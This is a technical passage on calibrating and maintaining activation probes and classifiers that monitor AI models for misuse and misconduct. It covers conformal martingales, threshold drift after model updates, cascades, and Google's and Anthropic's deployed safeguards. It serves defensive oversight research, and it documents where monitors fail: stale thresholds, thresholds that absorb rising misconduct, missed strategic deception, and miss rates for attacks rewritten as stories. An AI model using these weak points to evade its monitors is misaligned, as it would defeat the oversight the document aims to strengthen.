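This test checks for any change in the scores, but the false-positive rate depends only on the highest ones. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1% while lower scores stay the same, false alarms increase tenfold but the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, so the test will usually miss the change. With 100,000 scores in each set, the test can instead flag a change that barely affects false alarms. A gap of 0.6 points is then significant, and raising every score by just 0.015 standard deviations is enough to produce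 it. That would increase a 1% false-positive rate to only 1.04%.

A drift test also needs its own threshold, which an operator can set wrongly too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compares the average embedding of an AI agent's 100 most recent reasoning traces with a reference average. When the threshold was set by splitting 500 validation examples in half, the test flagged an unchanged agent about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because averages of 100 examples vary more than averages of 250. Using calibration samples of 100, the same size as the live window, corrected the error.

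### Conformal martingales

An operator who runs a test at the 5% level every day will get a false result about once every 20 days. Conformal martingales allow continuous checking with a limit on false results over the whole period. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, propose them for deciding when a model needs retraining. The method is a betting game against the claim that nothing has changed:

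1. Rank each new score among the calibration scores and all later scores so far, breaking ties at random, to get a p-value. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a capital of 1. Before each new case, choose a betting function f(p) that is never negative and averages 1 over that range.
3. Multiply the capital by f(p) once the p-value is known.
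4. Report a change if the capital reaches a limit c, such as 100.

A simple betting function is f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If suspicion scores rise, small p-values become more common and the capital grows. With a large calibration set, the capital reaches 100 after about 22 cases if normally distributed scores rise by one standard deviation just as the betting starts.

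If nothing has changed, no strategy can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the operator reports a change only when the capital reaches 100, the chance of a false report is therefore at most 1%, however long the operator keeps checking.

However, the capital usually shrinks while nothing changes. With the bet above, it typically falls by about 4% per case, to around 10⁻²⁰ after 1,000 unchanged cases. The same rise in scores would then take about 240 cases to detect instead of 22. Vovk and colleagues reduce this loss by splitting the capital among three options (betting on small p-values, betting on large ones, and not betting) and moving a little of it between them at each step.

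Another remedy is to compare the capital with its own past values. The CUSUM procedure reports a change when the capital has grown by a factor of c since some earlier moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth factors since every earlier moment and reports a change when the sum reaches c. Neither procedure limits the chance of ever making a false report, but *Testing randomness* (2019) proves that the average time to a false report is at least c cases. A service with a million requests a day that can accept one false report a month would set c at about 30 million.

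Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a change detector can have a long average time before a false report and still have a substantial chance of an early one. They also show that a standard martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to how long the data were stable beforehand. Their method starts a new bet at every step and combines the results, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In a simulation with a late change, their method detected it up to about 350 times faster.

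The choice of bet determines which changes the martingale can detect. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) points out that the simple bet detects changes in the average p-value but can miss changes in spread. If harmless scores spread out in both directions, very small and very large p-values both become more common and the average stays near 0.5. The function 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1), with a positive ε, is greater than 1 near both extremes, so these p-values increase the martingale.

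An operator who cares only about the alarm rate can bet on alarms alone, for example by doubling the capital when p is at most 0.01 and multiplying it by 0.99 otherwise. If the alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2%, the capital reaches 100 after about 85 cases. If the rate only doubles, it takes about 1,200 cases. This bet is unaffected by changes among scores below the threshold, which don't affect the alarm rate.

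A martingale can also be computed directly from activations. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) computed one from a robot controller's internal features, scoring each case by its distance to the nearest other case. The martingale rose sharply when the colour of the robot's table changed. Such sensitivity can be a drawback when the shift is benign. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. A martingale based on one model's errors detected the change after a median of 70 wines, compared with 29 for a martingale based only on distance to the training examples. But the distance-based martingale would have reacted just as fast if the predictions had stayed accurate.

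*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid reporting harmless changes. In its example, a model predicts sepsis, and a modest shift towards younger patients needs no response. A standard martingale on the inputs detects the shift, and the system then reweights the calibration cases to match the new mix. A second, weighted martingale signals a change only if reweighting is not enough, either because the inputs are too different or because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The second martingale needs true outcomes, which hospitals eventually get but operators of safety monitors mostly do not.

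If nobody acts on a report, the evidence of a change can weaken. The ranking includes recent cases, so a new kind of input gradually stops ranking as unusual and the capital stops growing. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some runs on red wine data.

### Labelling a sample

People can measure the false-positive rate by labelling a random sample of traffic. If p is the false-positive rate and n is the number of harmless cases in the sample, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 harmless cases and a rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. Ten false alarms in such a sample are compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At three minutes per case, labelling the sample takes 50 hours.

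Labelling alarms instead is a more efficient way to estimate the false-positive rate when misconduct is rare. Suppose reviewers check 500 of the day's 20,000 alarms, chosen at random, and find that 490 are false. That implies about 19,600 false alarms among roughly a million harmless requests, or a false-positive rate of 1.96%. The standard error is only about 0.01 percentage points, because the operator already knows the total number of alarms and has to estimate only the share that are false.

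Reviewers can also use labelled alarms to find out why the number of alarms rose from 10,000 to 20,000. If misconduct caused the rise, about half of all alarms are now true, whereas almost none are if harmless requests caused it. Checking even ten random alarms would usually distinguish the two causes, provided reviewers can recognise misconduct. They may not be able to recognise strategic deception.

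To find cases the monitor missed, reviewers have to label requests that did not raise an alarm, and random sampling finds them slowly. If ten in a million of these requests are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one. Even if reviewers find none in a sample of 3,000, the bad share could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 requests a day at a volume of one million.

When some labels keep arriving, the operator can use them to test continuously for harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a test that reports a change only when a chosen error rate has risen by more than an acceptable amount. The test works with delayed labels and controls false reports even when the operator checks the data repeatedly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with a second model's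 estimates of them. This reduces the need for labels, but the estimates have to remain informative on the new inputs. A false-positive rate that stays on target does not prove that inputs are unchanged, because one group's scores may have risen while another's fell. Gao treats the rate only as a diagnostic.

### When the model changes and the prompts stay the same

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied a different kind of benign shift by keeping the prompts fixed and replacing the language model whose activations the monitor reads.

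For each model update, the researchers trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using activations averaged over tokens. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts scored at or above it. Then they ran the same prompts through the model's successor, with the probe and threshold unchanged. To make the results depend less on a single calibration set, they split the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 different ways. They also trained five versions of each probe.

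The main results cover 16 updates of public models, two of which were tested on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. In one group of nine comparisons, most of the updates turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these comparisons. In the other nine, most of the updates started from models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in false-positive results.

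The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911. Scores for harmful and harmless inputs had moved up together, so the effect was almost the same as lowering the threshold.

Updating Mistral's instruction-following model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

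Further safety training may cause especially large changes. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned the Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with one of the safety datasets. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. They suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side.

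### Predicting the new false-positive rate

Most of these changes follow from the average and spread of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score s and predicts a new one:

new score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The predicted false-positive rate is the fraction of predicted scores above the threshold. The model predicted the change in this rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons with preregistered predictions, while a model that used only the change in mean did so in 73.0%. In the 22 comparisons where the rate changed substantially, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%, so including the change in spread improves the predictions.

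The two-moment model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains. For a practical check, Shire and Kim instead measured the averages and spreads on the stored calibration prompts and assumed a normal distribution. With T as the threshold and Φ defined as before, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check flags an update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 2.33, and the harmless scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1 before an update. If the update raises the average to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, G's numerator is about 10% and its denominator about 1%. G is then about 10, so the check flags the update.

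Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, which was true of about 103.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
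| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged combinations, because it reacts to changes that don't affect the false-positive rate. The AUROC rule, which flags a fall of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70, missed almost all the damage. Comparing the two models' activations can also miss damage. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, a standard measure of similarity stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

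The direct count did about as well as the estimated rate and does not assume a normal distribution, so it is the simpler choice for an operator who has stored enough prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten exceed the threshold before the update, so the count is noisy. The estimated rate uses all 1,000 scores and may be steadier, but it can be wrong if the highest scores do not follow a normal distribution.

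### Why an AUROC check can still be useful

The AUROC rule comes from Duan, who tested whether probes still ranked harmful cases above harmless ones after a model was updated. The tests covered four kinds of probe, two models and twelve kinds of update, giving 2,520 results across layers and repeated trainings. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of results after fine-tuning, but in at most 3.3% after the model's weights were stored at lower precision. Probes for personal information degraded most often, with falls that large in 57% of results, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

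By Duan's criteria, none of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons had gone stale. AUROC fell by a median of only about 0.009 after fine-tuning, against 0.037 in Duan's tests of the same fine-tuning method. The studies used different models, training data and monitoring tasks, and Duan's probes read only the last token. When Shire and Kim's probes read the last token, as Duan's did, AUROC fell by 0.048 in one comparison, but Shire and Kim had also changed the layer and probe settings. The cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

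An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold and the ranking. The ranking check needs labelled harmful prompts, but the operator can reuse those from training or testing. If there are too many monitors to test at once, Duan's predictor can help decide which to test first. It uses information available before the update is tested, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls than the alternatives did.

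Models other than activation monitors also need their thresholds recalibrated. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) tested six small models for deciding when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across the six, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it used another's threshold.

### Repairs after a model update

The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. This needs no new labels. Shire and Kim tested it against other repairs on the nine comparisons in their first group, using 1,000 prompts to set each new threshold.

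| Repair | Resulting false-positive rate, as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Same rank in traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Same rank in traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Re-standardising on half harmful, half harmless prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
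| Re-standardising on traffic | 4.7 to 24 |
| Realigning activations (ridge map) | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 |
| Realigning activations (Procrustes map) | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 |

Restoring the false-positive rate also loses the extra detections that came with the false alarms. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection fell from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. An operator who has labelled bad cases could instead set the threshold to limit missed detections, as Schirmer and colleagues do in a second version of their method. They found that keeping misses low caused many false alarms.

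Keeping the threshold at the same rank means setting it at the same quantile of traffic scores. If 1.4% of unlabelled requests scored above the old threshold on the old model, the operator chooses a new threshold that 1.4% of requests exceed on the new model. This works if the share of harmful requests stays the same.

Re-standardising changes the probe's inputs by recalculating, on the new model, the average subtracted from each activation and the standard deviation used to divide the result. Shire and Kim's probes were trained with values calculated from a set in which half the prompts were harmful. If the operator recalculates them on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, an ordinary harmless prompt ends up near the point that used to lie between the two groups, and its score rises. The method works much better when the recalculation uses the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts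 as in training.

Realignment converts the new model's activations into the form the old probe was trained on. The operator runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. In Duan's tests, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70 in all 111 results that needed repair. Realignment also preserved AUROC in Shire and Kim's tests, but AUROC measures only ranking, and the false-positive rate was still off target. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to set a new threshold.

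### Why stored prompts cannot represent new inputs

Stored prompts can be used to check the threshold after a model update because the update changes their scores much as it changes those of similar live requests. If only the inputs change, every stored prompt keeps the same score, so the check would find nothing wrong, however many false alarms the new inputs cause. For example, scoring the original 192 replies in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* again would still have produced no false alarms, even though replies to the new request templates produced many.

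When the model and the inputs change together, an operator who can still run the old model can measure the two effects separately. These rates are invented:

| Harmless prompts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 1% | 4% |
| Fresh | 3% | 12% |

The top row shows the effect of the update alone, and the left column the effect of the new inputs alone. Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts would correct the 4% rate but could leave the rate on fresh prompts well above target. Shire and Kim describe another recent study with the same limitation, in which re-setting restored the rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to set the original threshold.

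When legitimate inputs change, the operator needs new harmless cases, which a random audit can supply. The 1,000 cases labelled to measure the false-positive rate are enough to set a threshold for a 1% target with the order-statistic rule, but measuring the new threshold's false-positive rate requires another sample. If the change affects only one product or subject, the operator can set a separate threshold for that group and leave the others unchanged. All the reference data used to check and reset thresholds need protection from tampering.

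### Updating the threshold from feedback

If labels arrive steadily, the operator can adjust the threshold after every case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced such a method for prediction sets, making the cut-off stricter or looser according to recent errors. Applied directly to an alarm threshold, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

Here α is the target false-positive rate, η is the step size, and e is 1 if a harmless case raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. With a 1% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.99η, and each harmless case that raises no alarm lowers it by 0.01η. These changes cancel out when 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. If harmless scores rise by one standard deviation and η is a tenth of a standard deviation, the false-positive rate jumps to 9.2%, then falls to about 2% after roughly 250 harmless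 cases.

The rule needs no assumption about how inputs change. Adding up all its steps over n harmless cases gives

average false-positive rate − α = (final threshold − first threshold) / (nη)

If the threshold never moves more than five standard deviations from its starting point, the average false-alarm rate over 100,000 harmless cases is within 0.05 percentage points of the target. The rate can still be far too high for a while after each change. A large η shortens that period but makes the threshold jump more when inputs are stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a version that adapts to the size of the shift, so the operator does not have to know it beforehand.

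Monitors usually get only part of this feedback, because people review alarms but not the cases that raised none. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which a search system learns which document was right only if it returned that document. Its method assumes the data come from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares guarantees for several kinds of partial feedback, including feedback that arrives only some of the time.

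When misconduct is very rare, the operator can estimate the false-positive rate by reviewing only the alarms, because counting every other case as harmless adds almost no error. But this doesn't reveal missed misconduct, so a threshold re-set this way can keep the false-positive rate on target while detection gets worse.

### Thresholds that absorb misconduct

The updating rule depends on reviewers separating true alarms from false ones. If an operator skips the review and treats every alarm as false, the rule will hold the total alarm rate at 1%. When misconduct increases, the extra alarms will raise the threshold until the rate returns to 1%. The alarm rate will look normal, but the monitor will miss cases it would have caught before.

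Shire and Kim measured this effect for thresholds kept at the same rank among traffic scores. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% as the model changed, detection was 21% to 32%, compared with 35% to 72% for thresholds set on stored harmless prompts. When the harmful share rose to 25%, detection with the same-rank thresholds fell to between 4% and 7%.

A slow rise in scores is especially likely to push the threshold up unnoticed, because each update looks small. An operator can guard against this by limiting how far the threshold may move without a person's approval, and by keeping count of the cases that exceed the original threshold. If that count grows, reviewers can label a random sample of the cases between the original threshold and the current one. If they find misconduct, the threshold has risen too far.

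## Evidence from deployed systems

Google and Anthropic have put activation monitors into products and published figures on them. The figures from live traffic are mostly refusal rates, which include true alarms as well as false ones. The more detailed error rates come from test sets.

### How Google set the threshold on its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on their findings when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini. In their paper, they report no false-positive rate for the live probes but explain how they set thresholds in their tests.

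They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on a validation set. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false-positive rate on "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. But the validation set contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so hard negatives had no influence on the threshold. The quantity to minimise was therefore

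(50 · false-positive rate + 5 · miss rate) / 55

A one-percentage-point increase in the false positive rate counts as much as a ten-point increase in the share of attacks missed. If ten requests in a million are attacks, one missed attack counts about as much as 10,000 false alarms under these weights.

An earlier version of the rule gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The next table gives error rates under both versions for the probe design the researchers selected for further tests. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads each prompt as text and judges whether it is an attack.

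| Test set | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| Coding requests padded with repositories | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
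| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks padded with repositories | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

Giving missed attacks less weight when setting the threshold cut false positives on coding requests by about 70%, but nearly doubled the share of short attacks missed. Kramár and colleagues considered the misses too frequent and raised their weight. The rule that set the threshold also picked the best of 100 training runs, so the two probe columns may come from different runs as well as different thresholds.

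With the final weights, the probe flagged short security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. The researchers consider occasional false alarms on these questions acceptable. The probe probably flagged seven of 61 multi-turn conversations, since the published percentages for that set are all multiples of 1/61. With so few conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

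### Long inputs

The padded and short coding requests come from the same set, so comparing them shows how the added code changes the false-positive rate. The effect depended heavily on how the probe pooled its token scores.

| Pooling method | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Softmax attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
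| Softmax attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest rolling average (selected design) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

An attention probe computes a number, a, from each token's activations. Softmax then gives each token a weight proportional to eᵃ, with all the weights adding up to 1. Suppose one harmful token has a = 5 and every other token has a = 0. The harmful token gets 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt but less than 0.02% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the harmless tokens determine the score.

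In results from Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which is what dilution would produce. However, they write that softmax attention over-triggers on long inputs, which could happen if a long document contained a few harmless tokens with both a large weight and a high score.

The MultiMax probe design prevents dilution by using only the highest-scoring tokens. It has several "heads" that score tokens in different ways, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. But extra text can raise these maximums, and with 20 heads the probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

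As a compromise, the selected design slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest average. A harmful passage that fills a window keeps its full score however long the document is, while the other nine tokens in a window usually dilute the score of a single stray token.

If scores were normally distributed, padding would have raised harmless scores by about 0.2 standard deviations for the selected design, 1.3 for MultiMax and 3.2 for MultiMax with 20 heads. The effect of this benign shift therefore depended largely on the pooling method. A higher threshold for long inputs might have made the MultiMax probes usable, but error rates at a single threshold can't show whether it would have.

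Training on long inputs also solved most of the problem for softmax attention, but training then took 22 times as much compute. The selected design performed nearly as well without being trained on any long inputs.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a cheap monitor to decide which cases need an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues put two thresholds on the probe's score:

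1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
2. If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system raises an alarm.
3. If it is between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

The method for finding good thresholds starts by sending every case to Flash. It then returns cases to the probe from the top and bottom of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. Returning a case sometimes reduces the error, because the probe can be right where Flash is wrong.

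The best pair of thresholds gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This advantage is uncertain because many of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data. The share of cases sent to Flash was 8% in the paper's main results but about 3% in an appendix.

Benign shift can make a cascade use more compute and raise more false alarms. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed, with the lower threshold 1.41 standard deviations above their average and the upper one 3.09 above it. The system then sends 7.8% of harmless cases to the language model, and the probe alone flags 0.1%. If harmless scores rise by one standard deviation, the language model gets 32% of harmless cases and the probe alone flags 1.8%. The language model can clear many of the cases it gets, but reviewing them takes four times as much compute as before.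 The cases flagged by the probe alone never reach the language model, so those false alarms rise 18-fold.

### Anthropic's combination of probes and text classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no upper threshold at which the probe can raise an alarm alone:

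1. A linear probe reads Sonnet's activations as it processes the exchange and writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the text.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

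The probe can screen everything because it needs so little computation. By the paper's estimate, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Two training choices reduce false alarms. First, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. They use a running average for the same purpose in deployment. Second, they give more weight in training to the tokens that the probe rates most harmful, so a confident mistake anywhere in a harmless reply carries a large penalty. This matches deployment, where one false alarm stops the whole reply.

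Anthropic tested the system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For a service with a million requests a day, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If only ten requests in a million involve misconduct, nearly all of those refusals are false, so the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate.

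The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. The paper's own version of that older design is a closer comparison, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate systems, built from text classifiers alone, refused less than the probe system (0.038% and 0.036%) but needed far more computation. Adding the probe therefore helped mainly by reducing computation and increasing resistance to jailbreaks. Testers found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the system with the probe.

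### The calibration to WildChat

For its comparisons of individual classifiers, Anthropic set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The older design and the first intermediate system used the same target, but their refusal rates on live traffic were lower by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6, respectively. Moving from a public dataset to the company's own users therefore lowered the refusal rate, unlike in most of the research tests. However, these two systems took only text as input, and the paper does not restate the calibration for the final system, which includes the probe.

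The stages of a cascade can have different goals, as in the second intermediate system. Anthropic set its first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected from earlier testing, because the second stage cannot catch an attack it never receives. To limit false alarms, it set the second threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when used alone.

A threshold chosen to meet a target flag rate on general conversations may produce a different rate for specialists. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The 2025 classifiers had a similar weakness on hard chemistry questions.

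Combining a probe with a text classifier may help with such requests if the two make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The published correlation does not cover harmless requests, so it isn't direct evidence that the probe and the classifier would raise different false alarms.

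Requiring agreement between stages gives some protection against benign shift. In the earlier example with normal scores, suppose the second stage flags 1% of the harmless cases it receives, both before and after the shift. The false-positive rate of a cascade like Google's then rises from about 0.18% to 2.2%, or from 0.08% to 0.34% without the upper threshold. The protection is weaker in Anthropic's system, because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score, and weaker still if the same new inputs cause errors in both stages.

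OpenAI's 2025 systems use another kind of first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier decides whether content concerns a dangerous topic, such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines only the content that does. If more biology students used the system, the second stage would have more content to examine even if the first made no mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report whether either stage reads activations, or any false-positive rate.

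### Claude Fable 5 and rerouted requests

Anthropic handled alarms differently when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It sent requests that set off its classifiers to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had tuned them cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

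The announcement calls the classifiers "separate AI systems" but does not say whether any of them read Fable's activations or what data Anthropic used to set their thresholds. Anthropic had previously used probes to detect cyber misuse. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* describes probes that monitor the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 as it writes, but Fable's classifiers may work differently.

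According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

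The margin was widest in biology, where the first version of the classifier blocked almost every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in testing. Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules that define harmful and harmless content, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Raising the old classifier's threshold might also have cut rerouting, but it would have let through more of the requests Anthropic wanted to block.

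The 85% figure covers all biology-related rerouting and includes no count of harmless requests, so it is not a fall in the false-positive rate. The figure also depends on what Anthropic wants to block. The updated classifier still reroutes work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers usable for both good and harm. By Anthropic's definition, the classifier is working as intended when it reroutes a vaccine researcher's request in these fields, though the researcher might call that a false alarm.

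Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another of its models.

Anthropic's standard classifiers may interrupt legitimate malware analysis, so the company offers verified security professionals versions that block less. This works much like setting a separate threshold for a group that an attacker can't join just by rewording a request.

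Telling users about an alarm lets them report a mistake. Silicon Canals reported an exception to this practice at Fable 5's launch: when the system detected work on developing frontier language models, it gave worse help without telling the user. Users can't dispute an alarm they don't know about, so complaints would undercount false alarms of this kind.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the quoted passage, he does not say whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or raised too many false alarms, or whether they read activations. The two errors are related because a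 more capable model makes each missed attack more harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. That lower threshold produces more false alarms unless the classifier also gets better at ranking requests.

### Comparing the published rates

The companies' figures count different things:

| System | Reads activations? | Threshold set on | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe, research tests | Yes | Short labelled prompts | 0.7% of short harmless coding requests flagged |
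| Anthropic's older design | No | WildChat, 0.1% refused | 0.073% of production requests refused |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, final system | First stage only | Not stated for the final system | 0.05% of production requests refused |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Not stated | Not stated | Under 5% of sessions rerouted |

Only the first figure is strictly a false-positive rate, because it comes from prompts known to be harmless, while the others include true alarms.

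Fable's figure looks about 100 times that of the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but it counts sessions instead of requests. If a session contains 20 requests and alarms are independent, rerouting 0.25% of requests would affect 4.9% of sessions. If alarms cluster because one biologist's requests all trigger them, the rate per request could be much closer to 5%. Fable's classifiers also cover more topics, and each false alarm does less harm because a rerouted user still gets an answer.

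None of these figures shows how a false-positive rate changed after launch while the model and monitor stayed the same. Anthropic's shadow deployment lasted a month, but the published result is a single average. Weekly false-positive rates for each main group of users would be better evidence about benign shift.

### What supervised monitors can show about anomaly monitors

Where Google and Anthropic describe how they trained these monitors, they used examples of harmful requests. The results are therefore evidence about supervised monitors, and only part of that evidence applies to a monitor fitted to trusted examples alone.

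The findings about pooling should carry over fairly well, since averages and maximums respond to length in the same way whatever produces the token scores. The two-stage design can also work with any score, and an operator can measure an anomaly monitor's alarm rate in a shadow deployment before the monitor affects anyone.

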